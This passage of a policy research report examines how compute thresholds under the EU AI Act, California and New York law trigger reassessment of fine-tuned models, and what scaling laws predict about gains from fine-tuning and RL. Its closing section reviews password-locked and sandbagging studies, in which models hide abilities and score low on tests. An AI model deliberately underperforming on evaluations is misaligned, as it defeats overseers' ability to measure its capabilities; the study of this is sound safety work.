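Compute still accumulates over a model's lifecycle. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers must estimate the total before pretraining starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. The provider of the example model can use another 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before reaching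 the threshold, enough for full fine-tuning on 8.8 trillion tokens.

The compute total never resets, and the Act has no threshold above 10²⁵. A model that passes 10²⁵ in pretraining, as the leading models do, can therefore keep training indefinitely without its total triggering anything new. A training counter, by contrast, restarts after each full assessment.

The Commission also uses two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, providers count only compute that directly contributes to weight updates. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, they should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This wider definition includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to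 generate all 100 counts.

The choice of definition could matter a lot for RL. The Commission's annex does not mention a model's attempts during RL by name, but they closely resemble synthetic data a developer generates and filters. For the customer-service run described earlier, the wider definition would probably count all the compute, while the narrower one might count only about a ninth.

Providers can leave out compute used for evaluations, for failed experiments and for training the reward models that score attempts in RL. They can also leave out compute used to train the "teacher" in *distillation*, where one model is trained on the outputs of another. A developer that fine-tunes a weak model on 1,000 answers from a much stronger one counts the compute used to generate those answers and train on them, but not the compute used to train the stronger model.

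Estimates need only be accurate to within 30 percent. For a total of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that margin is 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough compute for about 450,000 of the small fine-tuning runs. This margin matters little when a regulator wants to identify very large models, but tracking fine-tuning would require a separate count of the compute used since release.

### Retesting under the EU Code of Practice

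The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but leaves the procedure to a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure in its chapter on safety and security. Companies can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof.

Signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" throughout a model's lifecycle. They can define these points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, the compute available when the model answers, or the model's access to tools and systems. They must describe and justify their choice in a written safety framework. Depending on the results, they then test more widely or carry out a full risk assessment.

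The Code thus lets developers use training compute as a trigger for the lighter tests, at whatever interval they choose, but does not require it. An earlier version gave "every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute" as an example of a milestone, according to a passage quoted in Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*. That range matched the multiples that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company applies the Code, names two possible triggers, neither based on an amount of compute: the release of an updated model, and a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed.

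The full assessment has stricter rules. Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a *Model Report* that justifies why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. Samwald and colleagues give the example of further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must complete the new assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version in the EU.

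The developer must assess a material change before releasing it, so users of a continually trained model do not receive the changed version while evaluators are still testing it, as they could under Anthropic's old one-month testing period. The developer can run the lighter evaluations on each update before release to find out whether the change is material. As under Anthropic's and Google's policies, small changes add up because each new version is compared with the last report.

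Signatories must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip the update if they will release a more capable model within a month, if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one they have already assessed, or if its capabilities, tendencies and access to tools "have not changed". OpenAI's version of the last exemption covers models whose capabilities have not *materially* changed. This difference matters for a model that trains every night, because something about it will always have changed.

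A developer could add a training counter to this system without any change to the Code. Each Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and if one of them occurs, that is grounds for updating the report. A developer could write, for example, that its justification covers up to 10²² FLOP of further RL on a certain kind of task. The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for capability improvements after the assessment, and a description of the developer's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The AI Office could use both to question the chosen number.

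The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Further training by the provider does not create a new model, so the 2027 deadline seems to apply to these models even if their providers have kept training them.

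### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to *frontier models*, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the definition on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by stopping pretraining early and doing the rest of the training through reinforcement learning.

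The example model has used about 6 percent of this allowance. Its developer would have to fine-tune it on another 223 trillion tokens, almost 15 times as many as it was pretrained on, before it became a frontier model.

SB 53 has a separate provision for changes to models already above the threshold. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law does not define a substantial modification in FLOP or any other unit. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

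The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework defined a substantial modification by a number of training steps or operations, the developer would be legally bound by that number. It could still revise the number if it published the revision and a justification within 30 days. Reaching the number would require the developer to publish a new report. A developer with no recent tests would have little to report, but SB 53 does not itself prescribe a set of tests.

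New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended this year, it counts compute the same way as SB 53 and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The original version also required a compute cost of more than $100 million, and separately covered models made by distillation from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed both provisions. The distillation clause would have covered some models that gained their abilities from a stronger model with little compute, and that count as small when the law considers only total compute.

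Neither state law appears to cover companies that fine-tune another developer's frontier model. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company that adds a million dollars' worth of fine-tuning to someone else's model has not used that much compute itself. The EU rule can apply to such a company, but only if its fine-tuning uses a third as much compute as the original training.

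The California Legislature's earlier *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) did set a number for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have produced a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. Below that level, the result would have remained a derivative of the original. The bill covered original models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, so the fine-tuning threshold was at most 30 percent of the original compute, close to the EU's third. Because the threshold was a fixed number of operations, that share fell as the original's compute rose, to 3 percent for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the large ones it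 covered.

The thresholds can be compared by how much full fine-tuning the example model would need to reach each of them:

| Rule | Threshold | Further tokens needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, another company's modification | One third of original compute (2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 5 trillion | Modifier becomes a provider |
| EU fallback, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 79 billion | Modifier becomes a provider |
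| EU, provider's own training | 10²⁵ FLOP in total | 8.8 trillion | Notification and systemic-risk duties |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ operations in total | 223 trillion | Model becomes a frontier model |

### Approving kinds of change in advance

American regulators of medical devices can instead approve some model updates in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That would be slow for software that learns from new patient data, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

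Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on data from a new type of scanner. For each change, it sets out a protocol covering the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results an update must achieve before release. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. The manufacturer does not release an update that fails its tests, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

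This approach need not depend on the amount of training. A manufacturer could retrain a device heavily and stay within the plan, but even a brief training run would fall outside it if it gave the device a new purpose. The approach fits the suggestion that a developer keep a separate threshold for each recurring kind of training. For example, a language-model developer might get approval for monthly updates on customer-service conversations, with a fixed algorithm and learning rate, a cap on tokens, and a short set of dangerous-capability tests before each release. Training on biology papers would need a full assessment, whatever its size.

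The comparison with medical devices is limited because a general-purpose model has no fixed list of functions. The FDA can ask whether a device built to detect tumours still does so at least as well after an update. Evaluators of a general-purpose model are looking for abilities that the developer did not intend to add, so passing the planned tests would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a medical device. A regulator would also need enough expertise to judge each plan, whereas checking a compute total is fairly simple.

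### The dispute over compute thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter to find models that deserve scrutiny, then using more precise tests to determine what safeguards those models need. The paper's argument relies partly on scaling laws, under which more compute tends to produce more capable models. A developer can also estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, when there is no model to test. The estimate is inexpensive, and outsiders can check it against records of hardware use. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

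Hooker replied in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models have outperformed much larger old ones. Better data, fine-tuning, tools and extra compute when answering can improve a model while adding little or nothing to its total training compute. Hooker recommends thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk.

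In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos accept that fine-tuning and the reuse of existing models can get around a threshold, and they look for ways to fix the law. Adding later training to the total, as California and New York do, is one such fix. It stops developers from avoiding the threshold by splitting one huge training run into several stages, but it doesn't catch a run that uses little compute and has a large effect.

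The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and can designate a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but must supply evidence. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. A large capability gain from fine-tuning could be such a change, in which case the Commission would reconsider the model's status based on measured capability, regardless of compute.

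Other responses concern the compute threshold itself. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon stop fitting that group. The Code's chairs have publicly suggested raising it to 10²⁶, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. Raising a threshold keeps the group of regulated companies small as training runs grow, but makes fine-tuning even less likely to push a model's total compute over it.

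Heim and Koessler's arguments best support using compute as a first filter, as they propose. An advance estimate is valuable before pretraining because no model exists yet. It is less valuable before a retest, because the developer already has the updated model and can run automated tests on it for a small part of the cost of a full assessment. Outsiders' ability to audit the count is the advantage that carries over best to fine-tuning. Hooker's objection is more serious for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Pretraining runs differ in compute by factors of thousands, which can outweigh many differences in data and method, but two fine-tuning runs of the same size may differ mainly in their data and method.

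Errors also have different consequences in the two roles. A company that a filter wrongly includes can contest the decision, and the Commission can designate a model that the filter missed. But if a retest trigger misses a dangerous update, the developer has no new test results that would reveal the problem, and may learn of it only from how people use the model.

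## What scaling laws predict about fine-tuning

The case for compute thresholds relies on scaling laws, which researchers established mainly for pretraining. The best known, the Chinchilla law, expresses a model's loss as the sum of a term that shrinks as the model grows, a term that shrinks as the data grows, and a fixed minimum. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes, this law assumes that the model sees each token only once. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, uses far less data and often repeats it, so researchers have fitted separate laws for it. All of these laws predict that equal amounts of training will produce unequal gains.

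### Supervised fine-tuning

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much pretraining on ordinary text helps a model learn to predict Python code. They compared fine-tuned models with models of the same size trained only on Python, and worked out how much extra Python the second group would have needed to reach the same loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted it with

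D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, N is the number of weights, and k, α and β are constants. For models pretrained on text, k is 1.9 × 10⁴, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Hernandez and colleagues approximate a model with no fine-tuning by putting a single character into the formula. For a model with a billion weights, this makes pretraining worth 50 million characters of Python. After a million characters of fine-tuning, it is worth about 600 million, twelve times as much. The second million characters add 13 percent and the tenth million add 2 percent. Testing every million characters would therefore allow a twelvefold gain before the first test and almost none between the ninth and tenth.

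The constants also depend on the pretraining data. When Hernandez and colleagues pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in languages other than Python, k rose to 2.1 × 10⁵ and α fell to 0.096. The billion-weight model would then start with eleven times as much effective data, and its first million characters of Python would increase that amount less than fourfold. The law applies only while fine-tuning data is scarce, and Hernandez and colleagues tested it only on Python.

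*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits the loss itself, using a model with 2.8 billion weights:

L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

In this formula, p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no training can remove. G is the *transfer gap*, the part of the bracket that no amount of pretraining can remove. The same amount of fine-tuning removes more loss in subjects with a larger gap.

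Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, tested models of 1 to 16 billion weights on translation and summarisation, and fitted

L = A / (X^α × D_f^β) + E

D_f is the number of fine-tuning examples, and X is the model size, the amount of pretraining data or the number of added weights. Because the terms multiply, doubling the examples removes the same proportion of the reducible loss, L − E, at every model size. That proportion depends on β, which ranged from 0.015 to 0.15 across tasks and methods. The fitted exponents imply that a developer who wanted to cut the reducible loss by 10 percent would have to multiply the data by these factors:

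| Task | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank adapter | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| English–Chinese translation | 2.1 | 68 | 1,100 |
| Multilingual summarisation | 3.4 | 34 | 68 |

Prompt tuning trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A data threshold calibrated on one cell of this table could be wrong by a factor of several hundred for another. The individual constants are also uncertain. For the same summarisation task, the fitted floor E was 0.98 with full fine-tuning and almost zero with prompt tuning.

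These laws predict a model's performance on the task in its fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning usually weakened a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, often more so as the fine-tuning data grew. They also found that fine-tuning could improve translation from languages outside the fine-tuning data. A developer who knew the scaling curve for the translation task would still have to measure both effects.

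### Reinforcement learning

A pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so its curve has to flatten eventually. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this curve, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

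R is the pass rate on held-out problems after C GPU-hours of RL, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In their largest run, each batch contained 2,048 attempts. The fit gave a C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours, a B of 1.70 and a ceiling of 0.645. With batches of 768, C_mid was 2,542, B was 1.92 and the ceiling was 0.610. From these constants one can work out how much of each run's total gain falls in successive blocks of equal compute:

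| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5,000 | 79% | 21% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 15% | 25% |
| 10,000 to 15,000 | 4% | 17% |

If a developer retested the larger-batch model every 10,000 GPU-hours, the model would make 46 percent of its total gain before the first test but only 0.4 percent between 90,000 and 100,000 hours. A developer who set the threshold using the rate late in one run, then started RL on a new skill, could underestimate the early gain about a hundredfold.

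The curve is also least reliable at the start of training. Khatri and colleagues usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fit because the reward rises quickly and almost linearly before it follows the S-shape.

The S-shape arises partly because this kind of RL learns by comparing attempts at the same problem. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85 percent of cases, leaving no difference in scores to learn from. At a 50 percent success rate, the attempts almost never all get the same score. At 99 percent, all 16 succeed in 85 percent of cases, so there is again usually no difference to learn from. A dangerous skill that a model almost never shows may therefore improve slowly at first and then quickly, even if the number of attempts per step stays the same.

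Khatri and colleagues could change the ceiling without adding training. In one recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model had a ceiling of 0.71, and it passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute that model used. Skills can also follow different curves within one run. According to the fitted curves, a model trained on mathematics and code together had made 55 percent of its total gain in code after 2,000 GPU-hours, but 32 percent of its total gain in mathematics.

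For a stable recipe, however, the forecasts were good. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the result at 100,000, and the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 across three repeated runs. A developer that kept its model, data and method fixed could use such a curve to schedule reassessments more often when gains are fast and less often when they are slow.

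### Newer RL laws and their limits

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a power law to models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Each doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, and that fraction grows with model size before levelling off. They used smaller models to predict how quickly the 72-billion-weight model would learn, and found that a power law of the same form fitted a second model family. Training on mathematics brought only marginal gains in code and science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

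*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses a simpler law, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of percentage points to the pass rate. In experiments on chess models with up to 1 billion parameters, this gain was larger for models pretrained on more tokens. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. A developer that moves to a new base model therefore has to measure the gain again, even if it keeps the same RL data and algorithm.

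If gains follow a logarithmic law, as in Thinking Machines' supervised experiments, each doubling of the training steps brings the same gain. A sensible schedule would then retest the model each time its total steps for that kind of training had grown by a fixed factor. The developer would need to keep this total alongside the counter that resets after each assessment, because that counter alone doesn't show where the model is on the curve. The developer also has to recognise when training has changed enough to start a new curve.

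The choice of curve matters most in extrapolation, which a trigger depends on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the S-shaped and the logarithmic law to the first 200 steps of two runs. Both laws fitted these early scores almost perfectly. The runs then continued to step 350, at almost twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic prediction, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for mathematics held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

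Performance on skills outside the training data is even harder to predict. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, many of the two models' scores on other tasks moved in opposite directions. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that no simple family of formulas fits every task, since performance improves with scale on some tasks and levels off or gets worse on others. They trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier results. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for an S-shaped scaling law. The network relies on past test scores instead of a measure of how much training was done, so a developer has to keep testing the model to use this method.

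Whether RL raises or lowers a model's score can depend on how many attempts the evaluator allows. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, RL often raised the chance of solving a mathematics problem in one attempt but lowered the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. A developer whose danger threshold is based on one success in many attempts would need a separate curve for that measure.

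### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues express an improvement as the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match it, which they call the *compute-equivalent gain*. Many of their estimates are lower bounds, which they obtained by finding a larger model that the improved one outperformed.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Cost of use, multiple |
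|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools such as a calculator (Toolformer) | >20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Using a web browser (WebGPT) | >13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Retrieving similar text | >43 on one data set | <3.3% | <1.1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | >26 on one benchmark | 0 | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | >9 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent software | >10 | 0 | 80 |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a verifier | >26 | 0.05% | 200 |
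| Training the verifier on reasoning steps | 8 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Selecting code samples (AlphaCode) | 6 | 0.45% | <2 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | 5 in science, >67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| The same, with majority voting | >6 in science, >2,000 in mathematics | 10% | >16 in science, >64 in mathematics |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on self-written coding puzzles | >22 | 0.04% | 1 |
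| Learning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | >3,900 at following instructions, none on many tasks | 0.31% | 1 |

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections gained as much from tool training as Toolformer, a model about a tenth of its size. Fine-tuning would use 0.1 percent of the model's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining compute, or 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A 20-fold gain would raise its effective compute on the relevant benchmarks to about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so each FLOP of fine-tuning would add as much effective compute as about 19,000 FLOP of pretraining. Anthropic's old rule called for a new assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute. The gain would span more than two of those intervals, while the model's recorded compute would rise by only 0.1 percent.

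The same calculation gives about 40 FLOP of pretraining per FLOP of fine-tuning for science benchmarks after training on cleaned text, and about 700,000 for the verifier trained on reasoning steps. That range is too wide for any single ratio between fine-tuning compute and capability. As the InstructGPT row shows, the ratio can also vary greatly within one run, depending on the task.

A model that matches one with 20 times the compute on arithmetic and factual questions does not match it on everything, because more pretraining brings broader benefits. Toolformer's results also depend on access to the tools. Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the scale of the original experiment, so the gain may be larger or smaller for a bigger model.

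These estimates date from 2023, and RL has since greatly increased the compute used for fine-tuning. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute, and report a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. In the chess experiments, the best split of a fixed compute budget gave 20 to 28 percent to RL, depending on model size. The joint law from those experiments improves on a single multiplier because it makes the value of RL depend on the base model and on how much RL it has already had. Anthropic informally estimated in 2025 that post-training yields a threefold gain each year across the industry, but this estimate does not separate the effects of different techniques.

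### Why steps differ in size

Steps differ in how far they move the weights, as well as in their position on the curve. Khatri and colleagues used the optimiser AdamW, which rescales each gradient by its recent size, so the distance a weight moves depends mostly on the learning rate. They set this rate to 3 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for RL, a 60-fold difference. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that many RL updates were too small to change a weight stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the updates changed far more of the weights, but performance was identical.

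The amount of data behind a step also varies. After tuning each method, Zhang and colleagues used batches of 128 examples for full fine-tuning and 16 for adapters, with a learning rate ten times higher for the adapters. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), the best batch size and learning rate for RL change with training compute as power laws. A developer that follows these power laws will change the size of its steps whenever it scales up. The word "step" is also ambiguous. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, one step meant generating 8,192 answers and then making several weight updates from them.

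A model should learn less from the same data each time it is repeated, and *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) cites attempts to model this decline in fine-tuning. In RL, though, repetition may do little harm. Tan and colleagues held the total number of training samples constant and varied how often each problem appeared. Results barely changed with up to 25 repetitions, but the model overfitted at 100. This may be because the model writes new attempts each time, so a repeated problem still supplies some new training text. A count of steps would therefore measure this training better than a count of unique examples, which would understate it.

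How much a model learns per step also depends on the reward. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes rewards for the final outcome alone as easy to produce but weak, whereas rules that score intermediate progress give more frequent feedback. A developer who switched from outcome rewards to progress rewards could get much more learning out of the same number of steps.

*Model merging* needs no training steps at all. If a developer has fine-tuned two copies of a model with weights W₀, producing W₁ and W₂, it can combine them as

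W = W₀ + a(W₁ − W₀) + b(W₂ − W₀)

where a and b set the strength of each change. The merged model can have skills that the two copies learned separately. For a model with 70 billion weights, the arithmetic takes roughly as much compute as training on a single token. A developer could add the training totals of both copies to the merged model's count, but a and b can change afterwards with no effect on that sum. The multiplier γ on an adapter allows the same kind of adjustment.

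### Distance from the last tested version

A developer could instead measure how much the current model differs from the version evaluators tested. This would capture the effect of a merge or a higher learning rate, and it would exclude training that left the model unchanged.

The size of the weight change is the easiest distance to compute, but it is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. *KL divergence* compares the two models' outputs. For a given prompt, it is the average of log(p₀/p) over answers drawn from the old model, where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the old and new models assign to an answer. The developer estimates it by generating answers with the old model and scoring them with both models. For the 70-billion-parameter example, a million tokens of answers would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a tenth of the compute for fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

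Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether these distances predict *forgetting*, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. They also trained a small image classifier, which let them run many variations. In the classifier, KL divergence on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent.

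*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link. Across its models, methods and data sets, the correlation between KL divergence and the drop in other skills was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27 percent of the variation. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. That estimate used only 100 examples per model, which may have added noise.

However, forgetting is a loss of capability, and a reassessment trigger has to detect gains. The results in *RL's Razor* are evidence against using KL divergence for this. RL and supervised fine-tuning reached the same accuracy on a new task, but RL did so with much less divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL converges to the successful model closest to the original. A KL threshold based on supervised fine-tuning could therefore miss an equal gain from RL.

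Raising a model's success rate on a task from 1 to 99 percent requires a divergence of at least 6.5 bits per answer, which is only 0.0065 bits per token over a 1,000-token answer. A change of tone that shifted the probabilities by 0.05 bits per token would produce a divergence of 50 bits over the same length and might add no capability. A trigger set between 6.5 and 50 bits per answer would fire for the change of tone but not for the new skill.

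KL divergence is more useful for ruling out a large change. Pinsker's inequality implies that if the divergence on a prompt is below 0.03 bits per answer, the probability of any outcome, including a successful answer to a dangerous request, has changed by at most about 10 percentage points. A developer could measure the divergence on the prompts from its last dangerous-capability assessment and postpone a retest if it stayed that low. Few substantial fine-tuning runs would stay below this limit. The measurement also covers only those prompts and the current model, so it cannot rule out an ability that appears once someone changes the prompt or trains the model further.

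## Experiments in which little training changed a model a lot

A trigger based on the amount of training fails if a run too small to set it off can still change a model a lot. Researchers have produced large changes by training on a single demonstration, a thousand worked solutions or one mathematics problem, and by training only thirteen parameters. The implications for a trigger depend on what the model could already do and how the researchers chose the training data.

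### Restoring a hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models and then tried to recover them. They trained models of 7 billion weights on good answers when the prompt contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. Each resulting *password-locked* model did well with the password and about as badly as the weaker model without it. The researchers then fine-tuned it on good answers, without using the password, and compared its new score without the password to its earlier score with it.

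For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information. The training repeated each demonstration many times but still used very little compute. If a demonstration has 1,000 tokens and the run goes through it ten times, training a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the compute for pretraining the same model on a trillion tokens.

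The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. For code and mathematics, the high-quality demonstrations came from GPT-4, a much stronger model. When trained on answers from the weaker Llama 7B, the locked model overtook Llama 7B but often stayed far below its hidden ability, no matter how many answers it trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried *expert iteration*, a simple form of RL in which the model attempts problems and then trains on its best attempts. Over 50 rounds, the model generated 32,000 attempts and trained on 3,200 of them. This recovered most of the coding ability but worked much less well for mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

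When a model was locked in both coding and mathematics, training on demonstrations in one subject also restored performance in the other. This could happen even when subjects had different passwords, but training on a subject that wasn't locked was not very effective.

One objection is that a lock added by fine-tuning may be shallower than a natural gap between ability and behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on very small models, with 18 million weights, that were locked from the start of training. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but still only a small amount. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that training also brought out hidden abilities in versions of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It cautions that a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning may be harder to unlock than one with a password.

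Installing a lock also takes little training. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes locks on eleven models, each installed by training an adapter on 160 to 240 questions. A small update could therefore lower a model's test scores while leaving the ability in place, and a light check after the update would give false reassurance. The paper's method for recovering the ability uses *activations*, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. It compares activations from about 40 pairs of honest and underperforming answers, and restores performance as well as fine-tuning does. Counting training compute or updates would not detect this method, because it acts on the activations and leaves the locked weights unchanged.

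### A thousand worked solutions

Password-locked models have a planted ability, but two studies from early 2025 found similarly large gains in an ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned it on 1,000 difficult questions, each with a long *reasoning trace*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions.

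Both teams also trained the same model on other data sets for comparison. AIME 2024 is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Study | Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | None | 0 | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| s1 | Random selection | 1,000 | 36.7 | 52.0 |
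| s1 | Selected only for variety | 1,000 | 26.7 | 54.6 |
| s1 | Selected for quality, difficulty and variety | 1,000 | 50.0 | 57.6 |
| s1 | The whole pool | 59,029 | 53.3 | 58.1 |
| LIMO | None | 0 | 16.5 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 25.8 |
| LIMO | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 42.9 |
| LIMO | Selected problems and solutions | 817 | 57.1 | 66.7 |

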